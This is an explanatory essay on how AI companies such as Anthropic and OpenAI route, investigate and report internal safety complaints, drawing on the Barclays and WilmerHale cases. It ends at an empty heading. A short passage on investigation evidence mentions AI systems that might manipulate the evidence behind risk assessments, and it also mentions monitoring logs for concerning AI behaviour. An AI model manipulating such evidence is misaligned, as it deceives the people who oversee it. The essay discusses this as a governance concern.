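When a complaint implicates the chief executive, passing it to someone else in management doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the false statement in "the misled board" appeared in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The RSO and the chief executive both approved the report, so neither can investigate it. Another executive may have had no part in the report, but probably reports to the chief executive or to someone who does. The president is the chief executive's sister. The Integrity and Compliance team can open a file, but it presumably reports up to the chief executive too.

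The same thing would happen at OpenAI if the complaint accused its chief executive. Compliance, Employee Relations, Security and Security's lawyers usually investigate misconduct there, and all of them would have a conflict of interest because they work for the chief executive. OpenAI's policy allows it to notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations but does not require it to. Four companies told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers, but a chief executive could still control the investigators' budget.

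A complaint against a chief executive therefore has to be passed to someone outside management as soon as it arrives, and the chief executive has to stay out of it afterwards. At Barclays, a British bank, the chief executive got involved in the handling of a complaint against him.

### The Barclays letter

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) was one of two regulators that fined the bank's chief executive, James Staley. Its *Final Notice* (2018) gives a detailed chronology of the case.

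In June 2016 a Barclays director received an anonymous letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a shareholder. It raised concerns about a man the bank had hired, the hiring process, and the part that Jes Staley, the bank's chief executive, had played in dealing with concerns about the man at a previous employer. The letter said copies had gone to other directors, but not to Staley. The compliance department opened a whistleblowing case, but within two days Staley had a copy, and senior colleagues asked him to address the board about it. He emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank who also knew the new employee.

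A similar letter, apparently from employees, then arrived in New York. Staley suspected a campaign against his hiring strategy and told the bank's security department to find out who had written the first letter. At a meeting the next day, senior colleagues, including the head of compliance and the general counsel, advised him against this, and he accepted their advice.

In July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report. Without checking, he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search for the author. Through contacts in the United States, the security department learned when and where the author had bought the postage and how much it cost. It could not get video of the purchase, and it never identified the author.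 The board found out in early 2017.

In 2018 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Staley a total of £642,430. According to the FCA, he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence but had not breached the requirement to act with integrity. The regulators also required Barclays to report to them every year until the end of 2020 on whistleblowing cases against senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

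The whistleblower had chosen a sensible recipient, and the compliance department had correctly opened a case. The arrangement failed because Staley kept receiving information and could give orders to a department outside the investigation. He got the letter itself, a monthly summary of whistleblowing cases that included this one, and an oral update from the department investigating it. SB 53 allows a company to leave accused officers out of its quarterly updates, but Barclays needed a rule that required it to exclude them.

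An AI company could easily have the same weakness, and tracing a complainant there might be much easier. Barclays had to look for video of someone buying stamps. An AI company may have logs of everyone who opened a set of test results, and only a few people may understand the tests well enough to have written the complaint. A company should forbid its security staff from looking for a complainant unless both the case manager and an independent director agree.

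Other parts of the case apply less well to AI safety complaints. The complaint was about hiring, so the investigators did not need to understand a technical dispute. They found the allegations unsubstantiated, so the case is not an example of a company burying a valid complaint. Regulators could each fine Staley 10% of his relevant annual income, whereas SB 53's penalties for breaking a safety framework apply to the company.

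### When the complaint accuses directors

If an employee alleges that one director knew a safeguard had failed and kept quiet, the other directors can form a committee without that person and appoint an investigator. If the complaint implicates most of the board, someone else has to appoint the investigator.

At Anthropic this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewer, according to its log of RSP updates. That power would be a useful start in "the misled board", but the review examines the information and reasoning in the report, while the complaint is about what the executives and directors knew. Anthropic could give the trustees a similar power to commission investigations of complaints. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and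 employees can together overrule the trust, even that might not be enough against determined founders.

The investigator's terms also matter. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR did not change its conclusions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. But an accused board with the same veto could keep the findings from everyone else. The RSP's rules for full external reviews are better because they let reviewers publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct, provided they do not disclose confidential information.

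OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors, so it would not be a safe choice for a complaint against the whole board. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that they may report to California's Attorney General violations of fiduciary responsibility, the duty that directors owe to the organisation. That may be the best option then, although it takes the complaint outside the company.

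### OpenAI's WilmerHale review

OpenAI had to appoint an investigator during a crisis in 2023, after its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, later said they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The directors who left when Altman returned had demanded an inquiry as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews.

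In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale found that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

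The summary also confirmed that the old board had accurately explained its reasons in public, one of which was that Altman had not been consistently candid. But it did not state whether he had misled the directors. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). The public did not learn what the investigators concluded about this concern.

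A fuller version may not exist. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, said the inquiry produced no written report. Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages.

Taylor and Summers had played no part in the removal, which made them more independent than the directors they replaced. But OpenAI had already rehired Altman when the two commissioned the review, and a finding that he had deceived the board would have called that decision into question. There is no evidence that this affected the outcome, though a detailed written report would have made that easier to judge.

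The review differs from an AI safety complaint because it examined a board's decision in a dispute about personal trust. In "the misled board", an investigator could compare a specific claim with the original test results, which should make a clear answer easier to reach. But the directors would face the same temptation to settle the leadership question and leave the factual one open. They should decide before a crisis who will appoint investigators, and require written findings that address each allegation.

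### Who should divert the complaint

The reporter, the case manager or an automatic rule has to detect that a recipient is implicated and send the complaint elsewhere.

Reporters often know about a conflict that does not appear in any record, such as a friendship between two executives. But they may not know who approved a decision, and a junior employee may be afraid to suggest that a senior person is biased. Letting reporters choose the recipient also has little effect if the recipient passes the complaint to the person they wanted to avoid. The Barclays letter was not addressed to Staley, but he had a copy two days later.

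A case manager can check the approval records and notice conflicts that the reporter missed. This works well when the implicated person is the RSO or a team leader, but badly when that person controls the case manager's job. The case manager might then decide that the complaint is too vague to send to the board, or give the accused executive an informal warning. Even a brave case manager may obey an instruction to hand over the file.

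An automatic rule does not depend on anyone's courage. For example, the reporting system could send every complaint that names the chief executive to the case manager and an independent director at the same time. But a rule covers only the situations its drafters foresaw. Anthropic's rule protects against a conflicted RSO but not a conflicted chief executive. A rule may also fail to catch an anonymous complaint that refers only to "leadership", and a complaint labelled as a safety concern may not trigger a check that applies only to misconduct.

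A company should use all three. The automatic rule should set the minimum distance between the complaint and the people it implicates. The reporter and the case manager should be able to increase that distance, but only the independent director should be able to reduce it.

### The strongest rule the arguments support

People who are accused in a complaint, or who made or approved the disputed decision, should not receive the complaint, choose its investigator, investigate it or rule on it. The same should apply to anyone who works under them, and to close relatives of any of these people. A manager of the accused can usually still rule on the findings, unless the complaint is also about how the manager supervised the work.

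If a complaint implicates the chief executive or the president, it should go the same day to a named independent director. That director should appoint an outside investigator from a short list the board agreed on in advance. If the complaint implicates the board, a body such as the LTBT should choose the investigator from the same list. The accused should not receive a copy of the complaint or any updates until the investigator needs their answer.

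Following the rule may be slow and expensive in "the disputed sign-off". Most of the people who understand the tests may work under the safety officer, so the company might have to pay an outside evaluator and wait for the result. The safety officer's staff can still explain the tests as witnesses. The rule also shouldn't prevent an implicated person from making a model safer. An RSO who hears that a test is missing should be free to restrict the model immediately, but not to close the case.

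Some managers will object that if complaints are easy to divert, complainants can choose whoever is most likely to side with them. The researcher might pick an executive known to oppose the release, or file the same complaint with one leader after another until somebody agrees. The concern is fair if the policy lets complainants choose from a list, especially if the chosen leader also investigates. Letting them choose would also be unfair to the safety officer, who deserves a judge that neither side picked.

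The company can prevent most of this by letting complainants choose who receives a complaint but not who investigates it. It should decide in advance who the substitute investigator is for each kind of conflict, and the case manager should keep one file for each dispute. A researcher who sends the same complaint to another leader would then get the same investigator, unless there was new evidence or a conflict that nobody had noticed.

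## How an investigation is opened, run and closed

Once a complaint reaches someone with no stake in it, the company has to establish what happened, rule on it and fix whatever went wrong. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed procedure for misconduct and a looser one for safety concerns. Anthropic promises to investigate every report that someone broke its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but the RSP doesn't specify most of the steps.

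### When a worry becomes a case

At Anthropic, staff can ask informally whether something might violate the RSP, but nobody has to investigate until someone files a report. An employee could come away from a sympathetic conversation believing that a case is open. Whoever answers an informal question should make clear that the question does not count as a report, and explain how to file one.

Employees can sometimes check the facts before they file a report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who asked for a model's biological weapons test results and learned that there were none would have a much stronger report.

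Under Anthropic's December 2025 policy, the responsible scaling officer (RSO) decided whether to investigate a report. In the February 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a prompt investigation, as it does in version 3.4 of the RSP. It also promises to document each report and its findings, and to take proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated. The promise to investigate is an improvement because an RSO who could decline to investigate could end a complaint without producing any findings for someone else to question.

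ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), the international standard on the subject, calls the first assessment of a report "triage". Someone categorises the report, takes any preliminary measures, sets its priority and assigns it. Triage should settle how quickly to act and who should investigate, not whether the complaint is true. OpenAI may drop a misconduct report if it is too vague. Before dropping a vague report, the case manager should use the anonymous channel to ask its author for details.

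### OpenAI's procedure for misconduct

OpenAI divides its handling of misconduct reports into seven steps:

1. Acknowledge: OpenAI aims to confirm receipt within two business days.
2. Assign: after a check for conflicts of interest, the report goes to the right team. An investigation team takes the lead if the allegation of a legal or policy violation is credible.
3. Find facts: the investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
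4. Analyse: the investigator or another appropriate team tries to determine whether a violation occurred.
5. Align: the investigator discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as human resources, and then agrees the outcome and any discipline with a manager.
6. Close: OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue. It also promises an update within 30 days of the initial report, absent extenuating circumstances.
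7. Check: for some concerns, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation or offer support.

The 30-day deadline is for an update, so an investigation can run longer. A fixed limit could make an investigator skip a witness, but an open-ended case could still be running when the model it concerns is released. The case manager could instead set a finishing date for each case, based on when the company must next make a decision about the model.

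The fifth step is the weakest because "alignment on outcome" could mean negotiating with the manager over whether a violation occurred. A manager reasonably has a say in discipline, but OpenAI should make clear that the manager decides only the consequences. The final check is also too narrow, since OpenAI lists it only for concerns about retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, and someone who reported a missing safety test may fear retaliation just as much.

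### OpenAI's review of safety concerns

Under OpenAI's policy, AI safety concerns get only an informal review. Compliance and relevant experts ask whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. The policy sets no deadlines for this review. OpenAI promises to tell anonymous reporters when the review is over, and warns that some employees will not be completely satisfied with the result.

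The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so a report of it may go no further than this review. But in the framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" reported noncompliance and to correct it where reports are substantiated. That promise dates from April 2025, before the current concerns policy. It apparently still stands, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) confirms that the company continues to use the Preparedness Framework.

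ISO defines an investigation as a systematic, independent and documented process for establishing facts and determining whether wrongdoing has occurred. OpenAI's review can end without anyone deciding whether the company broke the framework. In that case nobody has substantiated the report, so the promise to correct the breach never takes effect. OpenAI could argue that the two texts are consistent because a light review may be an appropriate way to investigate a minor breach, and intentional breaches count as misconduct anyway, but that doesn't resolve cases where the review ends without a decision.

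The best argument for the lighter review is that most safety concerns are probably good-faith disagreements between colleagues. In "the disputed sign-off", nobody broke a rule, so a formal investigation would do little for the researcher. In the lighter review, reviewers can go straight to whether the company should reconsider the decision, and can take the matter to a board committee without proving anyone was at fault. Staff may also raise problems earlier if doing so does not put a colleague under investigation.

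This is a good argument for handling safety judgement disputes informally, but it does not work for noncompliance reports. Suppose that in "the missed test" a senior executive knew the evaluation was unfinished, considered the risk and launched the model anyway. The company would have broken its framework, but the reviewers could find nothing to escalate because the right person had decided with sufficient information.

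The law gives OpenAI another reason to investigate. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the one SB 53 requires, so breaking the Preparedness Framework alone may not violate the Act. But both documents commit OpenAI to evaluating models before deployment, so skipping a biological weapons test would probably breach both. The engineer's report should therefore get a formal misconduct investigation even if the breach was unintentional, provided someone in Compliance notices the legal issue.

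Formally investigating every alleged breach need not be a burden, because an investigation into a trivial one, such as a form filed a day late, could be very short.

OpenAI has a separate plan for AI safety incidents, which employees can trigger by escalating a problem. Response teams determine the incident's root cause, scope and impact, contain it if necessary, and work on longer-term fixes. This process suits cases where a model has behaved dangerously. It may not cover a missing test that has not yet led to harm, and a team looking for a technical cause may not ask who broke a rule. Some cases will need both an incident response and a complaint investigation.

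### Working out what the framework required

An investigator cannot rule on noncompliance without knowing what the framework required, and many frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, not how they behave. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, and noted that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

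One such dispute became public in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance". If an employee had made the same allegation internally, the investigator would have had to interpret the framework before judging the release. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If the group had already decided this for the disputed model, someone else should interpret the framework for the investigation.

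An investigator would probably find it easier to prove that a missing test was a breach at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires every covered model to go through a set of automated evaluations before deployment. Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports and analyses of significantly more capable models, but version 3.4 of its RSP does not prescribe particular tests for each release. An Anthropic team could therefore skip a test that colleagues considered essential without clearly breaking the RSP.

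### Scope, evidence and interviews

*Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a Transparency International guide (Terracol, 2022), recommends that the person handling the case write terms of reference for each investigation that set its scope, methods and required skills. In "the missed test", the scope could cover whether the framework required the evaluation, whether anyone ran it, and who decided to launch without it. A clear scope stops the investigator from searching through unrelated messages. But the investigator should be able to widen it if, for example, the same team seems to have skipped other tests.

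The company should preserve the evidence before it tells the people involved. The evidence includes test logs, approval forms and messages, as well as the prompts, answers and model version that a legal hold would cover. The version is easy to overlook, but it matters because developers often update models, and results from one version may be a poor guide to the next.

As its models approach the ability to automate research, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems. Such logs would be very useful to an investigator, but they might reveal which employee had looked for the missing results. Anthropic also recognises in the RSP that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and manipulate the evidence. An investigator who uses an AI-written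 summary of the test logs should therefore check it against the originals.

Few people are good at both interviewing witnesses and judging machine learning experiments. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Internal Investigations of Organizations* (2025), which reproduces an ISO specification, advises companies to use investigators who have professional skills and experience and no conflicts of interest. For a technical complaint, a trained investigator could lead the interviews while an expert with no stake in the case helps write the questions and assess the answers. The expert should give a written opinion so that both sides can respond to it.

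Terracol recommends presuming accused people innocent and letting them respond, without revealing anything that might identify the whistleblower. In "the missed test", the investigator can do this by showing the team leader the empty results folder and asking for an explanation, without mentioning a complaint. The investigator in "the misled board" may not be able to do this, because the main evidence could be one employee's memory of a meeting.

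Some of the evidence may be too sensitive for the complainant or even the investigator to see in full. Test questions about making a pathogen could be dangerous if they leaked, and details of a model's design could be valuable to a competitor. The investigator may therefore need to write a full report for the decision-maker and a shorter one for the complainant. But a company could use secrecy to hide a weak argument. To guard against this, its complaint reports could follow Anthropic's rule for its public Risk Reports, which is to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. The company could also ask an expert who has seen the full version to confirm that the omissions do not make the conclusion misleading.

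### How much proof is enough

Neither OpenAI's concerns policy nor the RSP sets a standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be before the investigator accepts an allegation. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts usually require only that an allegation be more likely true than not, and workplace investigators commonly use the same standard.

That lower standard makes sense for noncompliance reports, because a company should not need near certainty before admitting that it missed a test. There is a case for requiring stronger evidence before finding that executives lied to the board, since the finding could end their careers. But too high a standard would protect the people best able to hide evidence. A company should choose its standard before it knows who is accused.

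Restricting a model should take less evidence than blaming a person. If no biological weapons test results are on file, the company does not know whether the model is safe to release widely, and should restrict it the same day. If the results turn up a day later, the company has lost a little revenue and annoyed some customers. The ISO specification treats interim remedial measures separately from the final plan, so a company that follows it does not have to wait for a finding before restricting a model.

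In "the disputed sign-off", the researcher should not have to prove that the model is dangerous. A 5% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, but a researcher who showed only that would lose if the standard were "more likely than not". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model. The investigator should assess whether the company's evidence meets that test.

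### What the possible outcomes mean

An investigation can end in different ways for different parts of a complaint, so the investigator should reach a conclusion on each allegation. There are four usual outcomes:

- Substantiated: the evidence supports the allegation to the required standard.
- Unsubstantiated: the investigator could examine the relevant evidence, but it did not support the allegation to that standard.
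- Inconclusive: important evidence was missing or too contradictory to support a conclusion either way.
- Outside scope: the channel does not cover the complaint, so someone else should deal with it.

An unsubstantiated allegation may still be true. Terracol cites figures from the hotline provider NAVEX, in which investigators substantiated 50% of reports from named whistleblowers and 39% of anonymous ones. Terracol also cites a survey of European companies in which 78% of respondents said that fewer than 2% of reports were abusive. The figures come from different groups of companies and are not about AI, but they suggest that most unsubstantiated reports are honest. Some of those will be mistaken, and others may be correct but hard to prove, so a company should keep protecting the reporter after the case closes. The chief executive of Barclays instead took "unsubstantiated" to mean that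 he could resume looking for the letter's author.

A substantiated breach may be fairly harmless. Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls it disclosed in 2024 posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. Investigators should report separately on whether someone broke the rule and how dangerous the breach was, because a company may otherwise excuse a breach that posed little risk.

Companies should not dismiss awkward complaints by calling them "outside scope", a particular risk when a policy covers only noncompliance. Terracol recommends directing people with other concerns to the right channel, but keeping a complaint in the whistleblowing system if its scope is mixed or unclear. It would be even better for the case manager to transfer an out-of-scope complaint, with the reporter's permission, because a nervous employee may not want to start again.

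These labels do not suit "the disputed sign-off", where everyone may agree on the facts. The decision-maker should instead confirm the approval with reasons, order more testing or change the decision.

### Feedback and appeals

Terracol recommends telling the reporter which allegations the company investigated, what limited the investigation, what the company concluded about each allegation and, in outline, what it will correct. The findings should remain preliminary until the reporter has had a chance to comment. The reporter's comments are especially useful in technical cases, because the reporter may be the only person who notices that the investigator examined the wrong version of a model. OpenAI promises to explain the outcome of misconduct cases "as transparently as we can", subject to privacy and legal obligations, but does not offer reporters a chance to comment on draft findings.

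Terracol also recommends letting both the reporter and the accused appeal if they think the process was unfair or poor. Neither OpenAI's concerns policy nor the RSP provides for an appeal.

A company worried that an appeal would simply repeat the argument could allow only one and limit it to conflicts of interest, ignored allegations, and serious errors of fact or method. Someone who had no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, and any restrictions on the model should normally stay in place until it is decided. Terracol thinks the company should reopen the investigation where necessary if the whistleblower brings material new evidence or arguments. This should be possible even after an appeal.

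### "The missed test" from report to closure

Suppose that the company released the model on 22 February 2027 and that the engineer files a report on Monday 8 March. The company would face different deadlines depending on which rules applied:

| Rules | Acknowledge the report | Update the engineer | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | 10 March (a target) | 7 April, absent extenuating circumstances | No fixed date |
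| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No fixed date | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Anthropic's RSP | No fixed date | No fixed date | No fixed date, but must investigate "promptly" |
| SB 53 | No fixed date | About 8 April, then monthly | No fixed date |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | 15 March | 15 June at the latest | No fixed date |

The SB 53 updates are due only if the engineer is a covered employee, and the EU deadlines apply only if the complaint falls under a member state's whistleblower law.

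On 8 March the case manager classifies the complaint as a noncompliance report, acknowledges it and checks who approved the launch. The case manager then tells the safety officer that the results are missing, without revealing who noticed. The safety officer restricts the model's answers about biology that afternoon and orders the evaluation. The company also preserves the test logs, the release form, the launch team's messages and a copy of the released model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could use its fast-track procedure for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly.

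On 10 March an investigator from the compliance team starts work with a testing specialist from another department. The logs show that nobody ran the evaluation on the released model, but the release form lists it as complete. Two days later the team leader explains that the team tested an earlier version in January and relied on those results. The specialist finds that the company trained the model further in biology after that test, so the January results were not an adequate substitute for testing the released model. The team leader had written in a February message that the final version needed its own test but that there was no time before the launch.

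The late evaluation finishes on 15 March and shows that the model is below the danger threshold. The company can lift the restrictions, but it still broke its framework.

On 22 March the investigator shows the draft findings to the engineer and the team leader. The engineer points out that another model from the same team also has no results on file. The investigator confirms this, and the company restricts and tests that model too.

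On 2 April the decision-maker finds it substantiated that the company released both models without the required evaluation, and that the team leader knowingly recorded the first model's test as complete. The investigator had also considered whether the safety officer knew about the gap. The decision-maker finds this unsubstantiated because the officer had relied on the release form.

At OpenAI, Compliance might have started by reviewing the case as a safety concern. The February message showed that the breach was intentional, which would have made it a misconduct case. Compliance should then have opened a formal investigation and counted the 30 days from 8 March, so that the wrong initial label did not delay the engineer's update.

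At Anthropic, the RSO would have been the default investigator but had relied on the false form, so someone else should have led the investigation. Even if the missing test breached the RSP, Anthropic would have had to notify the board promptly only if the breach involved a material safety risk. Since the evaluation went well, the directors might not have heard about the case until their next quarterly update.

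The company still has to take corrective action, which ISO defines as eliminating the cause of a failure to meet a requirement and preventing its recurrence. Running the test late does neither. The team leader may face discipline, but the release form also contributed to the failure because it let someone record a test as complete without attaching results. The company therefore changes its release software to block a launch until results for that exact version are on file.

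Someone then has to check that the change works. The final step in OpenAI's process for misconduct cases is to look after the reporter, not to check the correction. OpenAI also assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, and Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with the RSP's main procedures about once a year. Internal auditors could also examine the change. But a developer may release several models before an annual review reveals that a correction has failed. The case manager should keep the case open until someone outside the launch team has tried to release a dummy model without test results and the software has blocked it.

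## Whether complaint statistics go to the board or the public

If "the missed test" happened at Anthropic, the directors might first hear about it in a quarterly update, and the public might never hear about it. A company can give notice of a serious case so that someone can act on it, for example by holding back a model. It can also share periodic totals, which help people judge whether the complaints system works.

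Complaint totals are a poor substitute for telling the board or the public about specific warnings. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter from his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. An annual count of complaints would not have shown whether Anthropic had received such a warning.

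### What the directors receive

In its February 2026 reporting policy, Anthropic promises the board quarterly updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, whether substantiated or not. The December 2025 policy provided only for periodic updates, which could have meant once a year. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must also notify the board promptly, and it "may provide public notice". The Responsible Scaling Policy contains the same terms.

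Including unsubstantiated reports helps directors notice patterns they have reason to ask about, such as five such reports about the same team or an investigator who never substantiates any.

The prompt notice may come too late, because Anthropic has to give it only after someone has substantiated the report. Suppose an employee reports on 4 January that a safeguard has failed, and the investigation takes six weeks. The board might hear nothing until mid-February, when the model could already have been in wide use for a month. Anthropic should notify the board when it receives an allegation that would involve a material safety risk if true. This would cause some false alarms, but probably not many, since few employees are likely to make such serious allegations.

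Anthropic alone decides whether to notify the public, and the RSP gives no criteria for that decision. Anthropic's disclosure of four shortfalls in 2024 is encouraging, but it had judged all of them to pose minimal risk, so this doesn't show whether it would disclose a dangerous one.

The quarterly updates also cover only the RSP. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and that framework covers cyberattacks. The RSP sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so the updates might omit a complaint about a skipped cybersecurity test. If a covered employee made the complaint, SB 53's own quarterly reporting rule should still bring it to the directors.

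OpenAI's published arrangements mostly concern individual cases, which it may share with the board's Audit Committee or its Safety and Security Committee. SB 53 requires quarterly updates at OpenAI too, but a director who received only those could miss complaints from contractors and from employees the Act does not cover.

### What the companies have published

The closest thing to a published complaint figure appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Anthropic's assessment of the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

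That answer leaves out every other subject, so it would still be true if an employee had complained about a biological weapons test. It also relies on Anthropic's word. Elsewhere in the review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing. METR was writing about model behaviour, but the advice applies equally well to complaints.

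Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a natural place to publish fuller complaint statistics. The contents list of the February *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how external users can report problems but none on complaints from staff.

Anthropic already publishes other counts every six months. It discloses on its website that in the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Those reports are about users, so the total can't identify an employee. Publishing complaint counts is riskier because a total of one complaint about a safety test could point to a particular person.

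US lawmakers have asked OpenAI about its complaint figures. According to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman in August 2024 after former employees complained that the company stifled internal criticism. They asked, among other things, how employees were using OpenAI's new hotline. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public. The company did answer a different letter, from five senators led by Brian Schatz, according to Council's *OpenAI Reaffirms Commitment to AI Safety Following New Lawmaker Concerns*.

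### AIWI's levels of transparency

AIWI, the non-profit that assessed OpenAI's policies, runs a campaign for AI companies to publish more about their whistleblowing systems. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels:

- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy and gives contact details, but outsiders cannot evaluate the policy.
- Level 1: the company publishes the policy, including who can report, who investigates and what protection reporters get.
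- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as outcomes, retaliation complaints and the results of regular reviews.

OpenAI reached Level 1 in 2024 and Anthropic in December 2025. AIWI wrote at the time that Anthropic would be the first AI company at Level 2 if it published figures on usage and outcomes. It is unclear whether any company has published such figures since.

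The levels measure openness rather than quality, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures showing that most of its whistleblowers had suffered retaliation.

AIWI points out that companies in other industries already publish whistleblowing statistics. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% did so, mostly in their annual reports. Publication therefore seems practical, but readers can learn little about AI safety from a company-wide total that includes harassment and expenses fraud.

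### Which figures are useful

A board needs several measures because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What directors can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | How much staff use the channel | It falls when there are fewer breaches, but also when staff lose trust |
| Share anonymous | Whether reporters are afraid to give their names | Some named reporters may have assumed that colleagues would identify them anyway |
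| Share substantiated | How often investigators agree with reporters | A low share could mean mistaken reports or weak investigations |
| Days to closure | Whether cases drag on | An average of closed cases leaves out the ones still open |
| Corrections completed | Whether findings lead to changes | A new rule may count as a correction even if nobody follows it |
| Retaliation claims | Whether reporters say they have suffered for reporting | People who fear retaliation may be afraid to claim it |

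Directors should see the age of the oldest open case as well as the average time to closure. The average leaves out open cases, so a company that closed five easy complaints in ten days each and left a hard one open for a year could report an average of ten days. AIWI also suggests tracking how many whistleblowers later leave the company, which could reveal retaliation that nobody formally alleged.

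The company must also decide what counts as a report. Anthropic describes three main channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for RSP violations. A researcher might raise the same worry in the forum or the anonymous channel, but a count of noncompliance reports might include only those made through the anonymous channel. The count could then be low because staff trust their managers enough to use the forum.

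### Why a low count can mislead

Suppose staff at an AI company notice four suspected breaches of its safety framework each year, but because they fear retaliation, the probability that anyone reports a given breach is only 0.1. The expected number of reports is then 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year.

At a safer company, staff notice an average of 0.5 suspected breaches a year. They trust the channel and report each breach with a probability of 0.8, so the expected number of complaints is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year, the same as at the frightened company.

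If the reports are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Each company then has a probability of e^-0.4, or about 67%, of receiving none in a year. A director who saw a count of zero could not tell which company it came from. Waiting longer would not help, because both companies would expect two reports over five years.

An anonymous staff survey could help to tell the two companies apart. It should ask whether employees saw a possible breach in the past year, whether anyone reported it and, if not, why not. On the same assumptions, staff would notice at least one suspected breach in about 98% of years at the frightened company, compared with about 39% at the safer one. At the frightened company, 90% of suspected breaches would go unreported, compared with 20% at the safer one.

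Real survey results would be less clear. Several people may describe the same breach, and staff who distrust the complaints channel may distrust the survey too. Samples can also miss rare events. If six people at a company of 5,000 knew about a breach, a random sample of 200 employees would miss all six about 78% of the time. The company should survey everyone who tests models or approves their release, and have an outside organisation collect the answers.

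The wording of survey questions also matters. Anthropic's February Risk Report used a survey about how staff use AI models. METR (2026) criticised this use because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and cited its own research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Employees can probably report what they saw more reliably than they can estimate how likely they would be to report a future breach.

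Audits provide a second check on the reporting rate. If auditors found ten breaches that employees had already noticed, and employees had reported only one, the estimated rate would be 10%. The estimate would be rough, because the breaches that auditors find may be easier to spot or less embarrassing than the others, but it would not depend on frightened employees answering a survey.

Reporting rates at AI companies may be low. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors and found that many did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. One person said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually worried, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

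### How many reports to expect

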